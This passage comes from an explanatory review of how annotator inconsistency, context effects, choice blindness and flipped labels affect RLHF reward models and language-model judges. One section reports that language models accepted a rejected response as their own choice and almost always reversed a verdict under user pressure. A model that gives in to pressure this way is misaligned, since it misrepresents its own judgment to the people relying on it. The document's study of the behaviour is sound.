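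Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, focus more on distress than tiredness. They propose that annotators under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a fraction f of the labels come from annotators in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by δ, the share of labels favoring that response rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the share rises by 3 points, which turns an even split into 53% and adds about 0.12 to the fitted score difference.

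This is a systematic error, because the affected annotators all lean the same way. Shared working conditions would also make the data less informative than they look. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators:

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate how much such an error could grow in an ideally trained language model. If the penalty for moving away from the original model has strength λ, an error of Δ in the difference between two responses' scores multiplies the odds of producing one over the other by e^(Δ/λ). With a λ of 0.1, an error of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3. The same calculation applies to any consistent error, including the error from always showing one model second.

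These numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of annotators' choices. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label it for safety, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare responses. Their most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing material. Only a company with records of who judged what, and when, could check this. Outsiders could test whether finished models are especially comforting to distressed users, but a developer might have trained a model to do this on purpose.

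## Asking the same annotator again: later, in other words, or as a rating

An annotator swayed by display order, earlier items or fatigue may answer the same comparison differently the second time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested this with ten people and 75 comparisons. Participants judged pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Participants chose from five answers, ranging from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later they repeated the comparisons without seeing their first answers.

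Test-retest agreement is the share of comparisons on which an annotator gives the same answer when asked again. Here, two answers count as the same if they favor the same response, however strongly. The last column gives the error rate e that each level of agreement implies.

| First answer | Comparisons | Same response favored again | Agreement | Implied e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 34 | 73.9% | 0.15 |
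| Slightly better | 29 | 17 | 58.6% | 0.29 |
| All | 75 | 51 | 68.0% | 0.20 |

The samples are so small that chance alone could explain the gap between strong and slight preferences (p ≈ 0.17), and 17 out of 29 is compatible with a true rate of 50%.

The comparisons were also unusual because a language model had picked out the pairs that differed most. Ordinary annotation has more close pairs, so it might produce lower agreement. On the other hand, all 75 first answers named a winner, so any change to "about the same" counted as disagreement. If 10 of the 24 changed answers were "about the same", and a forced choice would have split them evenly, agreement would have been 75%.

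### From agreement to an error rate

If the errors are independent, two answers to the same comparison differ with probability 2e(1 − e), as in Birnbaum's true-and-error model, so

agreement = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving for the error rate gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For an agreement of 68%, the square root is 0.6 and e is 0.20, so one label in five would contradict the annotator's own preference.

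Assuming that an annotator's repeated answers are independent is a strong assumption. An annotator who always picks the left-hand response will give the same answer every time if the responses stay on the same sides, so high agreement doesn't rule out a systematic effect. Remembering the first answer also raises agreement, and a real change of mind lowers it.

The formula also assumes that every comparison is equally difficult. Suppose e is 0.05 for half the comparisons and 0.5 for the rest. Agreement will be about 70%, from which the formula gives an e of 0.18, but the average e is 0.275.

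A reward model's accuracy in predicting an annotator's choices can exceed the annotator's agreement rate, because agreement requires two noisy answers to match, while a prediction has to match only one. At an e of 0.15, a model that got every underlying preference right would predict about 85% of the labels. Researchers sometimes treat agreement as a ceiling on accuracy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences with the 73.9% agreement in the table.

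### Close calls and changed answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions many more times. They asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The larger of their two experiments had up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the analysis covers the 52 people who answered at least half the questions. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with random variation in which side each patient appeared on and the order of their details.

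On three of these pairs, nearly everyone favored the same patient, and participants made their own more frequent choice 99% of the time. On the other three, which divided the participants, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. These percentages are higher than test-retest agreement would be. Someone who tossed a coin 20 times would get about 59% by this measure, because one side nearly always comes up more often than the other. Allowing for differences between participants, two answers from the same person to one of the divisive pairs would match about 80% of the time.

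Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices, with a weight for each detail, such as the years of life a patient would gain. On the divisive pairs, participants changed their answers more often when the two patients' fitted scores were close (rank correlation 0.54). Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because people took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they gave their less frequent answer and 9 to 10 seconds when they gave their usual one. Few of the changes were misclicks, since a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

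The same annotators were almost perfectly consistent on easy pairs and much less consistent on hard ones, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so an annotator's error rate is not a fixed personal trait.

### No preference, or one made on the spot

An error rate makes sense only if the annotator has a preference that their answers can misreport. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many people seemed to answer without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

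An annotator may also be forming a new preference each time. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes salient, instead of recalling one from memory. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate. Similarly, an annotator may think of accuracy on one occasion and brevity on another.

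A single label looks the same in all these cases. Repeating the question, with the same wording and with different wording, can help to tell them apart:

| Annotator has | Answer to the same wording again | Answer to an equivalent wording |
|---|---|---|
| a settled preference | usually the same | usually the same |
| a preference constructed from the wording | usually the same | may change |
| no preference | the same about half the time | the same about half the time |

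Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF often treats non-attitudes and constructed preferences as if they were real values. They accept that constructed preferences can still be useful, and consider it defensible, for example, to train on a weak preference for A when an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. They are concerned about answers that have no preference behind them and answers that depend on things a model shouldn't learn, such as wording or display order.

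### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues re-analysed two datasets. In PRISM, people scored responses from several language models. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither dataset was built to test consistency, so the researchers looked for similar prompts rated by the same person. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and matched prompts whose lists were similar enough. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

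By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Both figures probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same response. In the other 71, the annotator scored two different responses to matching prompts, and one may have been better.

The PluriHarms figure includes differences that annotators were right to make. All the matches came from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. About 106 of the 240 differences came from annotators who rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which the paper's appendix classifies as consistent.

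The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 cases in PRISM where the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. One annotator scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 cases as follows:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | the greeting |
| Constructed preference | 14 | a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
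| Measurement artifact | 4 | a response that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these cases because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the cases show that large swings happen but not how often. The researchers don't say how many identical responses received similar scores. The classification also depends on their judgment of the content. They put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges under non-attitudes because they could think of no plausible preference about them, so the data can't independently confirm that the annotators had no preference.

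### Scores can move without changing a choice

People gave ratings in both datasets, and an unstable rating doesn't necessarily mean an unstable choice. Someone who uses the scale inconsistently might score a greeting 10 on one day and 100 on another, but still prefer it to a rude one every time.

Suppose an annotator's ratings on a 100-point scale vary randomly around their true values, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two ratings of the same response will differ by 15 points or more, enough to count as inconsistent, 38% of the time. But this variation mainly affects comparisons between responses that are close in value. The annotator will rate two responses in the wrong order 28% of the time if they are truly 10 points apart, but less than 1% of the time if they are 40 points apart.

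People can also be quite consistent when the question is descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the pairs again with the display order reversed. For each of three kinds of similarity, they gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, and no rating moved by more than one point. However, judging how similar two responses are is a different task from deciding which is better.

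### Two ways to ask about a reactor

Ghafouri and colleagues treated three of the seven PluriHarms pairs as the same request in different words. In one pair, about a nuclear reactor, the first request was for steps to override the boron controls and ignore the alarms, and the second was for a plan to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator rated the first 100 for harm and the second 0.

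| Request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Annotators differing by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

If a change in wording affects annotators in the same way, the average rating should shift. Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift, and its prompts may not be equivalent, since maximizing power sounds more like an ordinary engineering goal than rapidly increasing reactivity does. The security prompts are closer in meaning. Their average ratings are almost equal even though more than a fifth of annotators rated them very differently, so increases and decreases must have roughly cancelled out. These differences could be random error, or annotators could be reacting to the wording in different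 ways.

To separate the two, researchers would also need to show the same wording twice, which PluriHarms did not do. Nor would it be enough to look at how often people change their answers. If an annotator chooses A with probability p₁ under one wording and p₂ under another,

agreement with the same wording − agreement across wordings = (p₁ − p₂)²

where the first term is the average for the two wordings. If a new wording reduces the chance of choosing A from 80% to 60%, agreement falls by only four percentage points, from 60% to 56%. Comparing the shares that chose A under each wording would reveal the full 20-point effect.

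### Which annotators count as inconsistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis uses a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

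inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the annotator's ratings

A low ratio means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts in general. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who gives mild self-harm prompts a 20 and severe ones a 90 will have a higher ratio than one who gives them all a 90, but may be more careful.

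Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent annotators tend to be more lenient. The scale could contribute to this, because annotators who rate near the top have less room to vary. Dividing by each annotator's own variance only partly corrects for this. A strict annotator might rate every self-harm prompt between 95 and 100 but use the whole scale for other themes, which gives a low ratio for self-harm. A more lenient annotator who spreads the same prompts between 30 and 80 would have a higher ratio.

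The 18.6% may also overstate the effect of inconsistency. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% matches all 28 flips together if there were 150 prompts, in which case removing the less consistent half flipped only 11%. The less consistent half was also more lenient, so removing it took away one side of a disagreement between annotators, which might have flipped the verdicts even if every annotator had been perfectly consistent.

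### Inattention and better noise models

Inattention probably explains some of the PRISM cases. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the annotator who gave 47 to a response that only repeated the user's message hadn't read it. But they argue that inattention isn't the whole explanation, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently, and because they vary with wording and content. The kidney experiment supports this argument, since Boerstler and colleagues discarded every session with a failed attention check and still found that people changed their answers on difficult pairs.

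Another objection is that a richer statistical model could account for the inconsistency, for example with separate parameters for each annotator and item. They agree that such models exist but give two reasons why the models aren't enough. The first is that inconsistency tends in a particular direction, a claim that depends on the doubtful ratio above. The second, more convincing reason is that each kind of answer calls for a different remedy, and a developer can't tell from a noise parameter which one is needed. The remedies are leaving out non-attitudes, asking more carefully where preferences are constructed, and fixing the form or the instructions where people misunderstand the task.

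Repeated answers can't always show whether an annotator has no preference between A and B or is torn between good reasons for each, since either may lead to an even split. The Bradley-Terry model gives A and B equal scores in both cases, which summarizes the choices fairly. The distinction matters more for improving the task than for fitting the scores.

### Rating two responses and choosing between them

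Changing the form of the answer can also change the preference. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971 that people often chose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the gamble they had turned down. This is called a preference reversal. One explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money.

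In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for a similar mismatch in annotation. They collected ratings of single responses on a seven-point scale and, separately, choices between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. The ratings and the choice agreed for only 40.6% of 500 pairs, when about 33% would have agreed by chance.

In most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45% of the pairs, while the two methods produced opposite winners in 14.2%. Ties are common in ratings because the scale is coarse and people gave many responses the top score of 7.

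The mismatch may also arise because different people gave the ratings and the choices. Bansal and colleagues refer to "the annotators responsible for rankings", which suggests that others did the ratings. They measured how well one annotator's choice matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% between ratings and choices scored the same way. So switching from choosing to rating produced no more disagreement than switching from one annotator to another.

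Whether annotators rate responses or choose between them can still affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5. They used each to pick the best of 64 responses from the same language model, and human annotators judged these picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When the annotators chose between responses, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When the annotators rated responses instead, that advantage disappeared.

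For HelpSteer2-Preference, the same annotators rated and compared the responses. Wang and colleagues found an overall preference for one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. This is no contradiction, because a five-point scale can't show small differences. An annotator may think two responses both deserve a 3 and still find one slightly better. Across all pairs, the preference and the difference in ratings were closely correlated (0.90), so preferences for the lower-rated response were probably uncommon. But these figures are averages over several annotators, which could hide such reversals by individuals.

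Choices may also carry less noise than ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts on Chinese painting to judge 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition. Each expert scored the paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared 612 pairs. The experts agreed more closely when choosing between paintings than when rating them. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings.

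Zhao and colleagues report that this advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgments. Without that adjustment, some of it could come from random errors cancelling out more in the comparisons, because each expert compared each painting about 24 times per quality but rated it only once. However, Kendall's W measures agreement between experts, not whether each expert would answer the same way again. To calculate it, the researchers first used the Elo chess rating system to turn each expert's choices into a ranking, which removed any cycles in those choices.

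## The swapped-answer experiment, and how wrong labels affect a reward model

An annotator who changes an answer after three days may have forgotten the first one. A 2026 experiment tested whether people can lose track of a choice within seconds by showing them the response they had just rejected and asking why they preferred it.

The 50 participants came from the crowdwork site Prolific, and each judged 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. For each pair, they saw a conversation with the two responses side by side and clicked on the better one. After ten of the comparisons, they were shown a single response, labeled as their selection, and asked to explain in writing why they chose it. In four of those ten cases, the response was actually the one they had rejected, which makes 200 swaps in all.

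Participants pointed out only 18 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Two language models coded the answers independently and agreed every time. The models counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that they had not selected that response. Someone who criticized the response without mentioning a mix-up counted as having missed the swap, so the true detection rate is at least 9%.

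Further coding, again mostly by language models, compared each written reason with the two responses:

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this was the wrong response | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Something too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant in the second row praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which only the chosen response contained. Participants in this row remembered why they had made their choice, even though they didn't notice, or didn't mention, that the text on the screen was different. Participants clearly defended the rejected response in only about a fifth of the swaps.

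### Missing a swap or keeping quiet about it

Psychologists call this choice blindness. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) first reported it with photographs. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% by any measure. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the face they were handed had, and others by one that only the face they had chosen had, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were handed looked solemn.

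People may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computerized versions of the experiment with 64 participants and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants identified 135 of the 206 swaps they had not reported at the time. They identified 115 of 138 for color photographs but only 20 of 68 for black-and-white faces, and about six of those 20 could have been lucky guesses. Participants' pupils also widened more after swaps, including the ones they didn't report. Ten people in the color-photograph version never reported a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

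Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants were afraid to say something odd was going on. Both accounts may be right, since a convincing card trick is harder to detect than a wrong picture on a screen. The experiment with model responses was closer to the wrong picture, because a crowdworker who sees the wrong text may well blame the website and carry on.

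Even someone who truly misses a swap may have had a preference. Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated the face experiment with 32 people in Singapore (*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 2014). The participants reported 17% of the swaps. About six minutes later, they rated every face separately. They rated the rejected face higher than the chosen one in 23.8% of swapped pairs and 14.6% of unswapped pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Swaps narrowed the average gap between the two ratings, but this effect was gone two weeks later. Most of the original preferences therefore survived the swap.

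So the 91% is neither an error rate nor the share of labels that lack a preference behind them. In ordinary annotation, the form records the click and no swap follows, so choice blindness doesn't change the label. It matters more for quality control, because annotators who review their own work may miss a label that a software bug has reversed, and a fluent justification is weak evidence that the label is right. Measuring how often labels contradict the annotator's preference requires repeated comparisons, as in the test-retest studies.

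### Language models told that they chose the other response

The same project ran a version of the experiment with 15 language models from eight companies, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. Each model compared two responses and explained its choice. The next message thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected.

The models each accepted between 0% and 34% of swaps when their first answer was still in the prompt. When the prompt kept their choice but not their reasoning, some models' acceptance rate rose from near zero to over 50%. Open pressure had a stronger effect, and the models almost always changed their choice when the user correctly named it but argued that the other response was much better.

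These models have no record of an earlier verdict except the text in the prompt, so they can detect a swap only by comparing one passage with another. They also treat an answer differently depending on whose it appears to be. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model's tendency to stick with its earlier answer largely disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to a different model.

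None of this affects a judge that gives each verdict in a fresh prompt, because it has no earlier choice to be misled about. But if a developer asks the judge to confirm or reconsider its verdict, the wording of that request could change the label.

### Flipping labels on purpose

The project's other experiment measured how much wrong labels harm a reward model, whatever their cause. It randomly reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, then used them to train two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The models were tested on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

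Pairwise accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. The reward margin is the average amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. The margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy changed much less. These are the smaller model's results:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ordered differently than without flips |
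|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

With 30% of labels flipped, the model went from right to wrong on about 12.5% of test pairs and from wrong to right on 8%. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the net change in accuracy understates how many pairs were affected. Some of these changes would probably occur even if the model were retrained on the same labels from a different random start.

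The flips also came on top of errors already in the dataset. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping a random 16.3% would bring the total to about 30%. The thresholds therefore describe only added errors and aren't directly comparable with an annotator's error rate.

A further test used best-of-N selection, in which a reward model scores N responses and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. A separate "gold" reward model then scored the selected responses as a proxy for their true quality. Selection by a reward model trained on the original labels raised the gold score by 0.335. When half the labels were flipped, the gain was about zero, although the reward model's own scores for its selections kept rising.

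Neither result is surprising, because flipping half the labels at random removes all information about which response is better, and the highest of several scores tends to rise as N grows even if the scores are meaningless. The test shows that a developer can't rely on a reward model's own scores to tell whether selection is working, but it is weak evidence about the effect of flipping 10% or 20% of the labels.

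### Why accuracy survives

Suppose an annotator would choose A over B with probability P, and a fraction e of labels is then flipped at random. A label favors A if the annotator chose A and the label stayed the same, or if the annotator chose B and the label was flipped:

P(label favors A) = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = (1 − 2e)P + e

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P(label favors A) − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½)

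Flipping moves every probability towards one half. As long as e is below one half, however, a probability above one half stays above it, and a higher probability stays higher than a lower one. The score differences that fit the labels shrink, but the order of the responses doesn't change:

| Labels flipped | Fitted difference for a clear pair | Fitted difference for a closer pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
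| 10% | 1.42 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score, so it can stay the same while the margin between the two scores shrinks sharply. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found the same pattern in four preference datasets. As they flipped more labels, their reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy.

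Guessing is right half the time, so a model that keeps most of its best accuracy may still do little better than chance. If its best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of that means an accuracy of 55%. The worst result came from a model with 7 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF, while one with 350 million kept 89% of its best accuracy on the same data. This is evidence that larger reward models do not always tolerate more errors, although the 2026 experiment might suggest that they do.

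The formula doesn't fully explain the 2026 results either. A model that fitted the flipped labels exactly would lose half its margin by the time 25% of the labels were flipped, and sooner for clear pairs. The larger model didn't lose half its margin until 32.6% were flipped, so it can't have fitted them exactly.

A smaller margin may do little harm. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model that puts responses in the right order is enough for choosing the best one. In reinforcement learning the size of the differences between rewards matters too, but halving them all has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the original model, so a developer can compensate by halving the penalty.

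The lasting effect of flipped labels is a loss of precision. Flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the signal by 1 − 2e but leaves the random variation about the same, so for close pairs a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to be equally sure of the order, or 1.6 times as many with 10% flipped and 6 times as many with 30%. With too few labels, the order will be less accurate, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy in these experiments.

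*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a related result in a simplified model. When optimization isn't the bottleneck, the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Bradley-Terry noise can reduce the gain by a constant factor but doesn't change this growth rate.

### Labels decided by chance

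A context effect more often decides a choice the annotator would otherwise have found difficult than reverses a preference, which it rarely does. If something unrelated to quality decides a share f of labels, about half of those will match the annotator's preference by chance, so only about f/2 are wrong. Flipping 16.3% of labels therefore does as much damage as choosing 32.6% at random, and flipping 32.6% does as much as choosing 65.2% at random.

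"30% noise" can mean that 30% of the labels are random or that 30% are flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses random labels. With 25% random labels, a reward model still scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark, and it fell to about the level of guessing only when all the labels were random. In an experiment that flips labels, flipping 50% is enough to reduce the model to guessing, and flipping 100% would teach it the reverse of the annotators' preferences.

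If the developer randomizes the sides, a position effect is also equivalent to flipping some percentage of the labels. The strong effect from earlier, with b = 1, does as much damage as flipping 10% of the labels for the close pair and 5% for the clear one. An effect with b = −0.13 does as much as flipping well under 1%.

### Reversing the close pairs

In a targeted test, the 2026 project also flipped the 30% of training pairs with the smallest reward margins, instead of a random 30%, and this nearly eliminated the signal. The result looks alarming because annotators are least consistent, and context effects are strongest, on close pairs.

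But the test reversed every label in the group. This sets e to 1 for close pairs in the shrinkage formula, which turns P into 1 − P. The labels then consistently favor the worse response when two responses are close, and usually favor the better one when they are far apart. Like the choices of Tversky's student 1, these labels form cycles that no single score can fit.

Context effects make close pairs less predictable, which is different from reversing them. Suppose that 30 out of 100 pairs are close and the annotator chooses the better response in 60% of them, compared with 90% of the other 70 pairs. The possible outcomes are:

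| Labels for the 30 close pairs | Wrong labels among the 30 | Wrong labels among all 100 | Fitted score difference for a close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | 12 | 19 | 0.41 in favor of the better response |
| Decided by chance | 15 | 22 | 0 |
| All reversed | 18 | 25 | 0.41 in favor of the worse response |

At worst, chance adds three wrong labels, which hide an already small difference. The reward model learns nothing from these pairs, but it doesn't learn the wrong order.

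It might not have learned much from them anyway. Sun and colleagues used a reward model as a simulated annotator and had it rank ten responses to each prompt. When they trained new reward models on only the two middle-ranked responses, those models were often no use for selecting better responses.

A mathematical result also gives reason to expect reward models to cope with unreliable close pairs. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) studied classifiers trained on labels whose errors are concentrated on borderline cases. They proved that such errors preserve the correct order of the cases if the error rate is the same for both labels, stays below one half and falls as cases become clearer. In a test with handwritten sixes and sevens, they flipped about 30% of the labels, mostly for digits near the boundary between the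 two. Their classifiers still identified 94% to 96% of new digits correctly.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest measured preference strength improved a reward model. The researchers believed that most of those labels were wrong, so flipping them would have corrected more errors than it introduced. This result does not contradict the targeted test, because the effect of flipping a group of labels depends on how many were right before.

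The targeted test is therefore a poor model of display order, fatigue or a temporary change of criteria. It would be a fair model of an influence that made annotators prefer the worse response in most close pairs, but none of the human experiments described so far found such an influence.

### A tilt that looks like quality

The more realistic danger is an influence that always favors the same kind of response. If an annotator picks the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, the longer one gains 0.41 in fitted score, like the response that was always on the left in the earlier example. More generally, if a length difference of L adds cL to the annotator's preference, then

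fitted score = quality + c × length

This formula fits the choices perfectly, so more labels don't help. If length is unrelated to quality, the tilt towards longer responses will push the annotator towards the better response about as often as towards the worse one, so it may cause no more wrong labels than chance would. But the wrong labels it causes all favor the longer response, which gives a reward model a pattern to learn that random errors would not.

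Best-of-N selection shows the difference between random label flips and a bias toward length. Suppose 16 responses vary independently in quality and length, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best response by quality alone is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in quality. With enough labels, a reward model trained on randomly flipped data would choose the same response. If the score also includes half a point for each standard deviation of length, the selected response is on average only 1.58 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and 0.79 above the mean in length.

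Reinforcement learning can amplify the preference for the longer response much more. With the penalty strength of 0.1 used earlier, a score difference of 0.41 multiplies its odds by about 58, although the annotator favored it by only three to two.

Random errors may also make a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, more prominent. In the 2026 flipping experiment, the correlation between the smaller model's scores and response length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. The shrinkage formula doesn't predict this, because it shrinks every influence on a choice equally. One explanation is that length is easy to learn even from poor data, while accuracy and clarity take more labels. Some of the correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better.

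Test accuracy won't reveal annotators' biases if the same annotators label the test set. If they prefer longer answers, for example, a reward model that has learned this preference will predict their labels better than one that has learned only quality.

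## Measured cycles in comparisons of model-written answers

None of the studies discussed here reports how often an individual person's choices between model responses form cycles.

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but they measured cycles only for language models. At least 95% of the human labels come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. One comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later and still has the higher score. These labels pool the votes of many readers, and they can't form a cycle because they follow from numerical scores.

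*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the closest figure for human judgments, based on people's comparisons of summaries in the public dataset Summarize from Feedback. The choices contained no cycle in 98.4% of sampled sets of five summaries. However, five summaries make ten pairs, and the dataset has only about six comparisons per source text, so many possible cycles could not appear. The figure also mixes different annotators' choices.

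*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% test-retest agreement. As a rough guide, the error rate this implies would by itself produce cycles in up to about 16% of triads.

### Cycle rates of language-model judges

Researchers can have a language model judge every pair in both orders, as many times as they like. Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when these models act as judges. About 70% of the pairs in their test sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, so people wrote most of the answers.

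Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used machine-written summaries of 30 documents. For each document, four language models compared every pair of eight summaries, three times per pair, on each of four criteria. Eight summaries make 56 triads. These are the results for coherence, with an added column for the share of documents that would have at least one cycle if cycles were scattered independently across triads:

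| Judge | Triads with a cycle | Documents with a cycle | Expected if scattered | Worst document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% | 3.6% of triads |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% | 14.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% | 30.4% |

Across all four criteria, 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar warn that low averages hide this, but each document has 56 triads, so even a low rate of cyclic triads puts a cycle in many documents. For Llama, the share of documents with a cycle is about what we would expect if the cycles were scattered across documents. Mistral's cycles are more clearly concentrated, and its worst document had 17 cyclic triads. Choosing at random would produce 14 on average, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20, so Mistral's comparisons gave no usable ranking of those summaries.

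Cycles were most common for fluency, averaging 2.9% of triads, compared with about 2.1% for each of the other criteria. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so the judges were mostly comparing summaries of similar fluency.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found intransitive choices in 10.8% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B. The models compared responses from UltraFeedback, and the researchers varied the display order.

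### Why the rates aren't directly comparable

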